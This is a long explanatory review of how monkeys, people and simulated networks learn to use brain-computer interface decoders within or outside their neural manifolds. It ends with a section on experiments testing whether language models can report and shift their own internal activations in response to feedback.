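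In the first task, one neuron controlled the cursor and a target appeared either above or below the centre. Suppose the neuron fired faster when N.S. aimed up. Under the original rule, she succeeded if its firing rate was above a threshold for the upper target and below that threshold for the lower one. The researchers then reversed the rule, so N.S. could succeed by aiming away from the target, but she had to discover this herself.

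In the second task, two neurons controlled the cursor together. Their firing rates defined a point in a plane, and success depended on which side of a line the point fell. The researchers recorded the points that N.S. produced when aiming in eight directions. They then chose a new line that failed to separate the directions of the two targets on the screen but separated two other directions well. In one session, she saw targets 1 and 4 but reported aiming mostly at the positions of targets 3 and 7, which raised her score above 90%.

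The third task used a line that no direction could satisfy reliably. To find it, a search algorithm maximised

f = Σ min(left share, right share)

where the sum runs over the eight directions, and the shares are the fractions of calibration trials that fell on each side of the line. The maximum is 8 × 0.5 = 4, which would make every direction no better than a coin toss. The real lines fell short of this, so in each session one of the two targets remained solvable and the other did not.

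| Task | Sessions | Success with original rule | Success with new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, rule reversed | 8 | 89% | 21% at first, 84% after re-aiming |
| Two neurons, another aim works | 15 | 88% | 78% |
| Two neurons, no aim works: solvable target | 6 | 94% | 87% |
| Two neurons, no aim works: unsolvable target | 6 | 89% | 50% |

The drop for the solvable target was not significant (P = 0.13), so N.S. had not simply lost interest or become confused by the new rule. She reported that she tried several directions for the unsolvable target and none helped.

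### What her reports add

The reports matter most in the first task. N.S. scored about 21% for two sessions and part of a third, as expected if she kept aiming mostly at the target. She said she was doing so, while also trying variations such as faster movements. Then she reported that aiming the opposite way worked, and her score rose. In the following sessions, 80 of the 91 neurons that distinguished the two targets but did not control the cursor also reversed their preference. Her account, her score and the reversal in these neurons are all evidence that she re-aimed.

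N.S. failed for more than two sessions, even though the activity she needed was familiar and a simple change of aim would have produced it. Her slow start makes it more plausible that monkeys fail with some decoders because they never try the right activity.

Re-aiming also explains the two-neuron results well. Sakellaridi and colleagues inferred N.S.'s aim separately from the two controlling neurons and from other neurons. With the new rule, the two estimates matched on the same substitute target in about 50% of trials, close to the 48% agreement during calibration, when she aimed at ordinary targets. If the two controlling neurons had learned independently of the rest, the agreement should have fallen.

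As Sakellaridi and colleagues acknowledge, people do not always know what they are doing, so N.S. may have changed her strategy without noticing. Her reports also don't show where in the brain the learning happened. Most of the recorded AIP neurons became active only after the signal to move, so the new aim may have come from elsewhere, perhaps the human counterpart of the parietal reach region. *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, a study of two monkeys moving a cursor to remembered targets in three dimensions, fits the idea that the adjustment begins during planning.

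### How strong the failure is

N.S.'s failure resembles the monkeys' difficulty with outside-manifold decoders, but Sakellaridi and colleagues did not estimate a manifold. They defined the limit as what she could achieve by aiming her wrist. AIP neurons respond to mixtures of variables, and imagining a finger or foot movement might have produced the activity she needed. Because she was instructed to use only her wrist, the result is easier to interpret but does not show the limit of what her AIP neurons can do.

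The researchers call the missing activity "novel", which is not quite right for this task, because at a success rate of 50% the two neurons' activity already fell on the correct side of the line half the time. N.S. lacked an aim that would put it there reliably, whereas good control of the 2014 outside-manifold decoders required new patterns.

N.S. also had little time to learn. A session included 72 trials with the unsolvable rule, compared with 400 to 600 for the monkeys in 2014. The researchers used only six calibration trials per direction to judge that no aim would work. In one session, those trials suggested that the best available aim would succeed about 65% of the time for the unsolvable target, but she scored about 50%. She may not have found even the best familiar strategy, although with so few trials the gap could also be due to chance.

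This is good evidence that one person relied on re-aiming when it was available and did not find another way to learn within an hour. Sakellaridi and colleagues leave open whether AIP could learn the third task with much more training.

### Steering an avatar from inside a scanner

*Learning along the manifold of human brain activity via real-time neurofeedback* (Busch, Fincke and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger study that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow neural activity. Twenty people each took part in four or five sessions. In the first session, they used a joystick to steer an avatar to targets in a virtual arena while the scanner recorded activity in a network of brain regions involved in navigation.

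The researchers fit a 20-dimensional manifold to each person's recordings using T-PHATE, a nonlinear method developed for fMRI data in *Temporal PHATE* (Busch, Huang and colleagues, 2022). In later sessions, the scanner took a new image every two seconds. The software placed each image on the manifold and used one component to set the avatar's next turning angle.

All participants began with the component that captured the most variance. In the next two sessions, they used the component with the second most variance and the one with the least, in an order balanced across participants. A setting called Brain Control determined how strongly the decoded angle affected the avatar. It started at 20% in the first of these sessions and moved up or down after each trial according to performance, so its rise over a session measured learning.

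Learning was significant with the two leading components but not with the last. The share of variance along the trained component also grew in the sessions with the leading components, which suggests that people had changed their brain activity to suit the feedback. The 2024 report gives significance levels but no effect sizes. Everyone used the first component before the others, which complicates comparing it with the last. Comparing the second component with the last is fairer, but significant learning with one and not the other is weaker evidence of a difference than a direct test.

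The full study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026. A Yale University article about it, *Scientists Let People Play Video Games Using Only Their Thoughts* (Dalton, 2026), reports that participants gained control in less than an hour when the decoder followed their natural brain activity. Earlier fMRI interfaces often took as many as ten sessions to learn, and about a third of users never learned them. In some conditions, the amount of reorganisation in brain activity predicted performance, and the changes extended beyond the regions that controlled the avatar.

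Dalton describes the hardest decoder as one that required activity the brain does not naturally generate. The 2024 definition is weaker, because the last component is still part of the fitted manifold. It is the component along which activity varied least, so this decoder is closer to a difficult inside-manifold decoder in the monkey experiments than to an outside-manifold one. Noise can make up more of the signal in a low-variance component, so people may have failed because the feedback was harder to control or interpret, even if their brains could produce the required patterns. Sadtler had avoided this problem in 2014 by shuffling factors that varied by similar amounts.

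Nick Turk-Browne, one of the senior researchers, told Yale that the manifold "determines what people can learn, and how fast". Because each person had only one session with each decoder, the results are better evidence about how fast people learn than about what they can learn. Aaron Batista, who helped lead the 2014 study, said in Swanson School of Engineering's *A Pittsburgh discovery about learning comes full circle* (2026) that it was "a huge development" that the learning principles apply to the human brain. The study extends the general finding, that people learn more easily from activity that is already prominent, to many more people and to regions outside the motor system, but it does not replicate the 2014 test.

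### Learning to move a virtual tail

*De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* (Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba, 2022) seems at first to conflict with the evidence that the intrinsic manifold constrains learning. Using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures small voltages on the scalp, Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba trained 21 people who had never used a BCI, seven with each of three decoders. Each person completed 320 trials within two hours, alternating between resting and imagining a movement.

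One group imagined extending the right hand. Their decoder measured the 8–13 Hz rhythm over the left sensorimotor cortex, which normally weakens during such imagery. The score depended on

ERD = −10 log₁₀(P / P_rest)

where P is the current power of the rhythm and P_rest its power at rest. If the power halves, the score is about 3 decibels, and if it falls to a tenth, the score is 10, the top of the scale.

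A second group tried to move a virtual tail. Their decoder rewarded the same weakening at an electrode on top of the head, where imagining foot movements or turning attention inwards tends to strengthen the rhythm. Iwama and colleagues therefore called this decoder biologically unnatural and encouraged people to explore strategies. The remaining group used a whole-scalp decoder that the software retrained after every block of 20 trials.

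All three groups scored higher in the last four blocks than in the first four. The steady upward trend was clearest in the hand group (P = 0.0078, standardised effect size d = 1.86) and was also significant with the retrained decoder (P = 0.023, d = 0.97). It was not quite significant in the tail group (P = 0.055, d = 0.74).

The researchers reduced 645 EEG measurements to a three-dimensional map using t-SNE, a method that places similar states close together. They drew a line from the average resting state to the average imagining state and measured its angle to the direction that the decoder rewarded. The angle shrank in both the hand group (P = 0.016, d = 0.77) and the tail group (P = 0.016, d = 1.3). With seven people per group, 0.016 is the lowest P-value their two-sided test can produce, so the angle must have shrunk in every participant in both groups. The angle did not change significantly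 with the retrained decoder (P = 0.82), probably because the software was adapting instead.

Iwama and colleagues interpret the change in the tail group as a deformation of the manifold, but a person could also turn this line by switching to another familiar mental state, much as N.S. switched to another aim. They inferred from earlier studies of attention and foot imagery that the decoder was unnatural, without first testing which states each person could already produce. They asked participants to report their strategy after every block but published no analysis of the answers, which might have shown whether participants had produced a new kind of activity or chosen a suitable old one. Even for the hand group, they attribute the change mainly to the selection of activity patterns rather than the emergence of new ones.

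### One word for several objects

The EEG result does not necessarily contradict the monkey result, because "manifold" means different things in the two studies. They differ in what they measured, how they summarised the measurements and what they treated as unfamiliar.

| Study | Signal | Summary of activity | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadtler and colleagues | Spikes from about 90 units in 45-millisecond bins | Flat ten-dimensional subspace | Decoder with shuffled units |
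| Sakellaridi and colleagues | Spikes from one or two controlling neurons | No manifold | Rule that no wrist aim satisfies |
| Busch and colleagues | Blood flow and oxygen, one image every two seconds | Nonlinear 20-dimensional manifold | Component with the least variance |
| Iwama and colleagues | Scalp voltage, as power in five frequency bands | Three-dimensional t-SNE map | Rhythm that must weaken where imagery usually strengthens it |

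An fMRI image divides the brain into small volumes that each contain a great many neurons. An EEG electrode picks up the combined activity of roughly ten million neurons, mostly the synchronised part. Such signals can hide the difference between familiar and new patterns, which is the difference that matters in the monkey experiments. In the three-unit example, a sensor that adds up the units would register 2 for both the familiar pattern (1, 0, 1) and the new pattern (2, 0, 0).

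Conversely, if someone activates two brain regions in an unusual combination, the pattern across the whole brain may be new even though the neurons within each region vary together as they always have. Success or failure with an fMRI or EEG decoder therefore does not show whether activity in any local population left its own manifold.

Iwama and colleagues built each person's t-SNE map from the whole session, including the trials after learning, so the map cannot show whether learning produced patterns outside the set that existed beforehand. It also preserved only about 20% of the variation in the signal that the decoder used.

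Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, report a closer human counterpart to the monkey manifold. They recorded spikes from two paralysed people as they imagined reaching, on 143 days for one and 73 for the other, spread over more than two years. They reduced each day's activity to ten dimensions with PCA and rotated the results from different days to match as closely as possible. In one parietal area, a decoder trained on one day and tested on another identified the correct direction out of four 64% of the time after this alignment, compared with 35% when it used the raw activity. PCA without the rotation did no better than the raw activity.

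The participants had nothing new to learn, so this stability does not show that the subspace limits learning. But the same kind of recording would make it possible to repeat the 2014 experiment directly in people, shuffling factors in some sessions and units in others. Participants could also explain what they tried.

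## Simulated networks: where the constraint could come from

In a monkey or a person, experimenters choose the decoder but cannot control which connections the brain changes to use it. In a simulated network they control both, so they can let some connections change, freeze the rest, and see whether the network learns within-manifold perturbations more easily than outside-manifold ones. A match shows only that a mechanism could produce the monkeys' behaviour, and several quite different mechanisms produce a match. Harder tests are whether a model also reproduces the stable neural repertoire, the wide variation among within-manifold decoders, and the monkeys' eventual success with outside-manifold decoders when they trained in steps.

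Rival explanations attribute the limit on learning to the connections within the motor cortex, to the commands it receives from elsewhere, or to how well inputs can push its activity in the direction a decoder needs.

### Changing connections inside the motor cortex

In *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, Feulner and Clopath asked whether the motor cortex could learn by changing its own connections. They simulated 800 neurons with the equation

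τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼrⱼ + sᵢ

Here xᵢ is the internal state of neuron i, rⱼ is the firing rate of neuron j, and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from j to i. The term sᵢ is a brief pulse that signals which of six targets to aim for. About one in ten of the possible connections existed, and only those could change.

The network first learned to move a cursor through a random decoder. Feulner and Clopath then used PCA to find a ten-dimensional manifold and fitted an intuitive decoder to it. They made perturbations much as in 2014, by shuffling either the ten components or the neurons, and chose those that caused about the same initial error.

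To improve, the network has to turn an error in the cursor's velocity into an error for each neuron. The simulation did this with a matrix of feedback weights, F:

neuron errors = F × cursor error

If the cursor is too slow, F determines which neurons should fire more and which less. The correct F follows directly from the decoder. With the correct F, the network learned both types of decoder equally well, and its connections changed by about the same amount for both. So the network's wiring did not prevent it from producing outside-manifold patterns.

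A monkey does not know the decoder, however, and would have to discover F. Feulner and Clopath let the network run with the new decoder for 50 trials, without changing its connections, and estimated F by regressing the neurons' activity on the cursor's velocity. If T is the decoder and Σ is the covariance of the activity, the two versions of F are

F_correct = Tᵀ(TTᵀ)⁻¹

F_learned = ΣTᵀ(TΣTᵀ)⁻¹

The extra Σ restricts the learned feedback to directions in which the activity already varies. In the three-unit example, familiar patterns have the form (a, b, a). Suppose that a and b vary independently and by equal amounts.

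| Decoder | Correct feedback | Learned feedback |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0.71) |
| (1, 0, −1)/√2 | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | None, because the cursor never moves |

In the second row, unit 3 has no effect on the cursor, but the learned feedback still increases its firing because its activity has always risen with unit 1's. The feedback pushes the network toward a familiar activity pattern, so it can't move the network out of the manifold.

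In the full simulations, likewise, six trials gave almost as good an estimate of F as 50 did for within-manifold perturbations, but the estimate failed for outside-manifold ones. When the network used its learned feedback to change its connections, it improved by widely varying amounts with within-manifold decoders and did not improve with outside-manifold ones. Milder faults, such as moderate noise in the correct feedback or feedback that reached only some of the neurons, also favoured within-manifold learning.

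On this account, the monkeys failed because they lacked information about how to change, even though their motor cortex could have changed. This is a plausible explanation for failure within a single session. The simulated within-manifold learning also resembled the reassociation found in monkeys.

The model does worse on training over several days. Feulner and Clopath inserted three intermediate decoders between the intuitive decoder and the outside-manifold one. This worked if each step started from a network trained with correct feedback. The training failed when each step built on what the network had learned itself. Small errors in the feedback left the network's activity slightly misaligned with the next decoder, which made the next feedback estimate worse. Monkeys L and N succeeded with a similar schedule, so they presumably had another source of information, perhaps rewards for chance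 variations in their activity.

### The cost of turning a manifold

A different possibility is that outside-manifold learning needs more rewiring. Wärnberg and Kumar (2019), in *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*, assumed that local connections create the manifold and calculated how much those connections must change to turn it. Their networks had 1,000 neurons and held two variables in memory. The learnable connections had the form

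W = KΦ

where Φ reads the two variables from the neurons' activity and K feeds them back. K also sets the directions of the manifold, and in all three of the network designs they tested, Φ came out close to Kᵀ.

Rotating the directions within the manifold replaces K with KQ and Φ with QᵀΦ. Because QQᵀ is the identity matrix, the product does not change:

KQQᵀΦ = KΦ = W

A rotation out of the manifold acts on the neurons instead and gives QWQᵀ, which is usually very different from W. In the three-unit example, K could have the columns (0.71, 0, 0.71) and (0, 1, 0). Then KKᵀ connects units 1 and 3 with strength 0.5 and connects neither of them to unit 2. Swapping the two columns leaves every connection unchanged. Swapping units 2 and 3 connects unit 1 to unit 2 instead of unit 3 and changes six of the nine entries of KKᵀ. In the simulated networks, old and new connection strengths were highly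 correlated after a swap within the manifold and almost uncorrelated after a swap between neurons.

The algebra is correct, but it describes a different problem from the one the monkeys faced. Feulner and Clopath reproduced the result and traced it to how the simulation introduced the perturbation. Changing K rewires the network before any learning. When they kept the original connections and only set a new target for the output, both types of perturbation needed small changes. A monkey also starts learning with the connections it already has, and it doesn't have to turn the whole manifold to control a cursor. In Feulner and Clopath's networks, performance was good as long as the manifold after learning overlapped with the required one by about 40%.

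The calculation also favours explanations based on inputs, because if within-manifold learning leaves W almost unchanged, something other than W must link the old patterns to new targets. Wärnberg and Kumar's model allows for this, since its inputs can change the two variables without changing the manifold.

Simulated networks with different training histories give some support to the assumption that connections shape the manifold. In *De novo motor learning creates structure in neural activity that shapes adaptation*, Chang, Perich and colleagues (2024) trained networks on one to four reaching movements, then rotated the output by 10° for one reach that all the networks had learned. Networks trained on several reaches returned to roughly their original accuracy within 100 trials, while those trained on only one ended with errors about 20% larger. The advantage depended on the rotation fitting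 what the network had already learned, and earlier learning could hinder adaptation that needed a large change. If the motor cortex is similar, part of its manifold may come from the animal's past movements.

In *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, Godin and Thivierge (2026) instead place learning in the readout. Their rule tracks the few directions in which a network's activity varies most and adjusts only the weights that read out those directions, while the connections within the network stay fixed. After the network was trained on a reaching task, a rotation within the manifold had little effect on performance, but rotating the readout out of the manifold increased the error, more at 90° than at 45°. Confining the activity to a manifold also allowed learning with smaller weight changes and made it less sensitive to noise in the teaching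 signal.

These results suggest why low-dimensional activity might be useful to a brain area that has to learn to read it. They are less informative about the monkeys, because the experimenters fixed the readout and the monkeys' neural activity had to adapt to it. The simulated networks and the monkeys had similar difficulty with outside-manifold perturbations, but given this difference in task, the similarity is weak evidence that the same mechanism caused both.

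### Learning by choosing a different command

The woman who regained control of a cursor by aiming her wrist elsewhere may not have needed new connections in the recorded area. A mathematical theory of re-aiming addresses how far this strategy could go if the connections within the motor cortex never changed. Re-aiming is appealing because an aim can be described by a few numbers, which an animal could plausibly adjust by trial and error. Learning by changing connections would require a search among the motor cortex's trillions of synapses, and the brain has no direct information about how each one affects the cursor.

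In the model, a short list of numbers θ represents the command. Fixed connections turn θ into the activity of 256 upstream neurons, which drive 256 neurons in a simulated motor cortex. After one second, the decoder turns the motor cortex activity into an output y(θ). The best command for a desired output y* is the θ that minimises

|y(θ) − y*|² + γC(θ)

The first term is the error. C(θ) is a penalty on upstream activity that grows with the square of the firing rates, and γ sets its weight. Without this penalty, the model could produce commands that need impossibly strong activity.

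The modellers represented learning within a session by letting only two numbers in θ vary, the same two that had represented the target's direction during calibration. Varying these two numbers produced activity that filled about eight dimensions, because the neurons' nonlinear responses turn the flat set of commands into a curved set of activity patterns. Nearly all of those patterns lay inside the intrinsic manifold. Across 100 perturbed decoders of each type, the best commands brought the output much closer to the targets for within-manifold decoders than for outside-manifold ones.

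The three-unit example can be wired to behave this way. Suppose θ₁ raises units 1 and 3 together, θ₂ raises unit 2, and θ₃ raises unit 1 alone. If the calibration task uses only θ₁ and θ₂, every recorded pattern has the form (a, b, a), and the experimenter finds a plane. Activity could leave that plane if the circuit received θ₃. On this account, the manifold mostly reflects which commands the animal was using during calibration, and a pattern outside it may be one that no command has yet produced.

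This also suggests why monkeys need longer to learn outside-manifold decoders. When the modellers let more numbers in θ vary, the errors with these decoders fell. With about 15 to 20 numbers varying, the errors were as low as those with within-manifold decoders when only two varied. In some networks with other patterns of connections, fewer than ten were enough. Searching for the right values of that many numbers would take more practice, and intermediate decoders could guide the search.

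Re-aiming can produce changes that seem specific to individual neurons. When Jarosiewicz, Chase and colleagues rotated the effects of some neurons on the cursor, those neurons changed more than the others, as though the brain had identified them. Simulated re-aiming produced the same difference once more than two numbers could vary, although the model does not adjust neurons individually. It could also raise one neuron's activity above another's for most randomly chosen pairs, as in older experiments that rewarded monkeys for the activity of single neurons.

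The theory also made a new prediction, that a within-manifold decoder should allow faster movement towards some targets than others. Firing rates can rise a long way but can't fall below zero, so the patterns that re-aiming can reach form a shape like a cone pointing away from zero. Movement should be fastest in the direction that the decoder assigns to the average pattern in this cone. In the simulations, the correlation between a target's angle from that direction and the best progress towards the target was −0.66. In 46 within-manifold sessions with monkeys, it was −0.41 (P < 0.001).

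That is a success for the theory, though it leaves about 83% of the variation in the monkeys' progress unexplained. The result also may not be specific to re-aiming, because the bias comes from the shape of the set of available patterns. Any mechanism that kept monkeys within their old repertoire would probably produce a similar bias.

The theory's main gap is that it doesn't describe how an animal would find the best command or how long that would take. In the model, a computer finds it. The woman in the human experiment needed more than two sessions to discover that she should aim the opposite way. Re-aiming alone also doesn't explain the memory trace that remained when the intuitive decoder returned, because the old commands should have restored the old activity. The modellers suggest that the inputs may also carry information about the current context or a memory of the task. Other researchers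 have seen changes after days of practice, such as neurons with no effect on the task falling silent, which may require changes to synapses as well as re-aiming.

### Directions that inputs can reach

Both explanations so far focus on the difference between the two types of decoder. But the monkeys also learned some within-manifold decoders much better than others. Simulations of networks that receive feedback about the cursor suggest that this variation depends mainly on controllability, which helped explain why reversing a path through neural space could be so hard.

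Suppose an input of size 1 changes factor 1 by 1 but changes factor 2 by only 0.1. One decoder moves the cursor with factor 1 and another with factor 2. Both are perfectly aligned with the manifold, yet the second needs ten times as much input to produce the same movement. The network's own connections matter as well. In a linear network that follows

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ

the input u pushes activity along the columns of B at once, along those of AB one step later, and along those of A²B after that. A direction that appears only weakly in these matrices is hard to control, even if it lies in the manifold.

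The simulated networks were nonlinear, so the modellers calculated controllability separately at many points along the networks' activity paths. In the main simulations, each network received the target's position, a signal to start moving, and the current distance and direction from the cursor to the target. The simulated decoders, like the monkeys', controlled the cursor's velocity. Training included small, unexpected shifts of the cursor, which taught the networks to use feedback.

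The modellers then introduced 170 within-manifold and 135 outside-manifold decoders. They retrained only the connections that brought input into the network and kept its internal connections fixed. They measured recovery by comparing the hit rate h, the share of trials in which the cursor reached the target, before and after retraining:

recovery = (h_after − h_before) / (1 − h_before)

A network that went from hitting 20% of targets to 60% would score 0.5.

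| Median result | Within-manifold | Outside-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of hit rate | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Learning speed (arbitrary units) | 24 | 12 |
| Overlap with easily controlled directions, relative to the intuitive decoder | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The ranges of learning speeds overlapped. The middle 90% ran from 8 to 50 for within-manifold decoders and from 6 to 20 for outside-manifold ones, so the networks learned some within-manifold decoders more slowly than a typical outside-manifold one. Repeated runs with the same decoder gave similar learning curves, so the differences came from the decoders and not just from chance in training.

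A statistical model explained about 52% of the variation in learning speed using two measures, controllability and how much the feedback-driven flow of activity had to change. Models based on geometry, such as the angle between the old and new decoders, explained 19% to 26%. This comparison supports the importance of dynamics, but the first model could not have predicted learning speed in advance, because the change in flow could only be measured after the network had learned and so partly describes the outcome. A stronger test would use controllability measured before learning to predict how well a monkey will do with each decoder.

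The most revealing simulations changed how feedback reached the network by adding an upstream controller that learned to respond to cursor errors. When the controller could send only four independent signals, outside-manifold learning was poor, and giving the controller more adjustable connections didn't help. When it could send 12, the networks learned both types of decoder about equally well. Yet all the networks had similarly low-dimensional activity during the original task, so measuring the manifold alone would not have shown which ones could learn outside it. This matters for any claim that the manifold itself causes the limit. There were only three networks of each design, but one clear case is enough to show that a network with low-dimensional activity can still learn outside its manifold.

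### Changing inputs or changing the network

The same simulations compared two places where learning might happen. Retraining the input connections changed the overall flow of activity by about 15% for within-manifold decoders and 21% for outside-manifold ones. The internal connections still spread each input through the population as before, so the covariance of the activity hardly changed. The median similarity was 0.97 for within-manifold decoders and 0.94 for outside-manifold ones, where 1 means that the original dimensions kept the same relative amounts of variation. The networks reached new targets with much the same patterns in different sequences.

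Retraining the internal connections changed how activity spread from neuron to neuron. Networks then learned both types of decoder almost perfectly, but less of their activity stayed in its original dimensions and more of it lined up with the new decoder. This happened even in simplified networks with about as many adjustable parameters as the input version (800 compared with 700), so having more connections to adjust doesn't fully explain the extra learning. Monkeys show neither the equal learning nor the reorganised activity within a session.

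The modellers conclude that fast learning probably relies on changes in inputs. The evidence favours this view but does not rule out changes inside the motor cortex. The modellers' training algorithm could calculate how each connection affected the error through the new decoder, information a monkey lacks. Feulner and Clopath had also found that networks learned both types of decoder equally well under those favourable conditions, but a gap appeared when the feedback was noisy, reached only some of the neurons or had to be learned. In their model, within-manifold training changed the internal connections but left the manifold largely intact. Changes in inputs are therefore the most natural explanation for a stable covariance, but internal changes can sometimes produce one too.

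The feedback model is simplified in that the network receives feedback about the cursor without delay, while monkeys seem to compensate for a delay by predicting the cursor's position. Learning could also involve correcting that prediction, a process the model does not include.

### Looking upstream

Recordings from areas that send signals to the motor cortex could help distinguish between these explanations, because each places the change at a different point in the circuit.

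| What learning changes | Expected activity upstream |
|---|---|
| Connections within the motor cortex | Mostly the same, apart from any signals sent back by the motor cortex |
| The command, through re-aiming | A familiar pattern that used to accompany a different aim |
| Connections carrying input to the motor cortex | Possibly the same, but with a different effect on the motor cortex |
| An upstream controller | New responses to the same target or cursor error |

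The third row complicates the test because, even if upstream neurons behave as before, the learning could have happened in the synapses that carry their signals to the motor cortex.

*Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, by Ferrea, Morel and Gail, reports some of the relevant recordings. Two monkeys used activity in the primary motor cortex and the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, to move a cursor to remembered targets. In some sessions, neurons in the parietal reach region also contributed. After 160 ordinary trials, the experimenters rotated the cursor's movement by 30° for about 300 trials. The monkeys' errors started at about 20° and gradually shrank.

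Each trial included a delay between the appearance of the target and the signal to move. The experimenters trained a second decoder on activity from this delay in the ordinary trials, then applied it to the rotation trials. In the frontal areas, the planned movement shifted away from the target in the direction that would counteract the rotation. The cursor had not started to move, so the shift must have come from earlier learning rather than from seeing an error on that trial.

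The shift also appeared in neurons that had no influence on the cursor. During movement, frontal neurons outside the decoder shifted 59% as far as those controlling the cursor in one monkey and 94% as far in the other. In the parietal reach region, the corresponding figures were 14% and 37%. The pattern of covariance stayed almost the same in all the areas. Re-aiming predicts these results, but a change that began in an upstream controller could produce similar ones.

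The parietal evidence is weaker for the planning period. The shift was significant only in the neurons controlling the cursor in one monkey and only in those outside the decoder in the other. A parietal change also doesn't show that the adjustment started in the parietal cortex, which could receive a copy of a command formed in the frontal areas. Ferrea, Morel and Gail think the monkeys mostly adjusted without a deliberate strategy, but they can't exclude one, because the delay gave the animals time to choose a new aim.

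The rotation is the larger limitation, because a monkey can correct for it by aiming 30° to one side. Re-aiming is most likely to work in this kind of task, so signs of it there are weak evidence of what happens when an experimenter shuffles factors or units. Recording from the premotor and parietal cortex while monkeys learn the shuffled decoders would be more informative, particularly over the days in which new patterns emerge.

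Feulner and Clopath suggest another test, which is to prevent connections within the motor cortex from changing. If learning depends on changes in those connections, both types of learning should be impaired. If within-manifold learning relies only on re-aiming, it should be largely unaffected. The intervention would have to spare the synapses where input arrives. A drug that blocked plasticity throughout the motor cortex would also block it at those synapses, so a failure to learn would be consistent with either local or input plasticity.

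## Whether language models learn along directions they already use

A language model's connections stay fixed unless someone trains it, whereas it is hard to stop a monkey's connections from changing while it learns. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with fixed connections could shift their own internal activity in response to feedback. The models did this best along directions that had a clear meaning or in which their activity already varied a lot. Later experiments suggest that much of that success came from the sentences the models wrote. Related studies train models further to test whether they learn a new task with the directions they already have or add new ones.

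### Activations and in-context learning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Li and colleagues used, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. A token's activations at one layer define a point in activation space, the counterpart of neural space. They depend on the earlier text as well as the token itself, so the same sentence can produce different activations in different conversations.

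A model's weights, the strengths of its connections, change only during training. A model can still learn a new task from examples or feedback in a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. Li and colleagues compare weight changes to the lasting changes in synapses that build up over hours or days. By that analogy, in-context learning is closer to a monkey's first session with a new decoder than to two weeks of practice.

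### Feedback from a model's own activations

Li and colleagues took 1,200 short first-person descriptions of moral or immoral behaviour. They used half to find directions in activation space and the other half for the experiments. For each sentence they averaged the activations over its tokens, giving a single point h, and computed a label from a chosen direction w:

label = 1 if w·h is above the median, otherwise 0

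Suppose there are only two activations, the average for a sentence is (3, 1), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. If the median projection across all sentences is 2, this sentence gets the label 1.

The researchers tested directions that included principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512, ranked by how much the activations varied along them. They also fitted a direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences. They gave four Llama 3 models and three Qwen 2.5 models up to 256 labelled sentences and then one of three tasks.

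| Task | Sentence | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Chosen by the researchers | Predict the label |
| Explicit control | Written by the model | Produce activations that match a requested label |
| Implicit control | Chosen by the researchers | Produce activations that match a requested label |

In the control tasks, the two labels were swapped in half the runs, so a general tendency to respond differently to "1" and "0" could not have produced the effect.

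The models' reports became more accurate with more examples. They were most accurate for the moral direction, and more accurate for early components than for late ones. A simple classifier with access to all the activations did much better than the models, so the activations contained information that the models' reports did not reflect. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) adapted the reporting task so that models predicted how strongly their activations represented one of two competing answers to a question. The models often did this well above chance.

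### A small space of control

Li and colleagues measured control as the difference between the average projection when they requested label 1 and the average when they requested label 0, divided by the standard deviation (Cohen's d). Dividing by the standard deviation puts all directions on the same scale, so a late component does not score lower just because activations vary less along it.

Explicit control was strongest for the moral direction and significantly stronger for early components than for late ones. It also tended to be stronger in larger models and deeper layers. Llama-3.1-70B sometimes pushed its activations along the moral direction beyond their usual range. Implicit control followed a similar pattern but was much weaker, and was close to zero in early layers.

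The researchers then asked how selective the control was:

precision = effect on the target component / average effect on the measured components

Precision was above 1 on average for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512. They concluded from this that the models could control a space of between 32 and 128 dimensions, far fewer than the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

That estimate is rough because it rests on seven components and assumes that those in between behave similarly. A precision of 1 is also a weak standard, because it means only that the target moved as much as the average component. Prompts aimed at an early component usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other directions did. Activity may therefore tend to shift along the early components whatever the task requires, much as changes in engagement shifted the monkeys' activity whether or not the new decoder rewarded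 that shift.

Li and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the 2014 monkey experiment, but the resemblance is partial. Component 512 is a direction in which the activations vary little, so it is more like the weakest component in Busch and colleagues' brain-scanning study than like an outside-manifold decoder. Li and colleagues fitted the components to 600 sentences, and 600 averaged points can define at most 599 directions. They did not test any of the remaining 3,497 dimensions, where a true counterpart of the outside-manifold condition would have to lie.

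### When the words do the work

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model could succeed at explicit control without any access to its own activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are about helping people, the model can write another sentence about helping people, as anyone who saw the examples could, and reading that sentence will produce the right activations.

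They extend the objection to implicit control. A model told to imitate label 1 may prepare to write something kind, and traces of that preparation could remain in its activations after the researchers substitute their own sentence.

Their experiment used no examples and kept the words constant. They told the model to repeat one sentence and maximise a score, without explaining how they calculated it. After each repetition they returned a score from 0 to 100, for 50 turns. The score came from a classifier that measured sentiment, moral acceptability or truth from the model's activations. Some sessions rewarded one side of the distinction (positive sentiment, for example), some rewarded the opposite side, and others gave random scores.

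The random and opposite scores were necessary because the activations drifted under all three kinds of feedback. At the middle layer, the classifier's estimate of positive sentiment rose over the session in every condition, so only a difference between conditions can be evidence of control.

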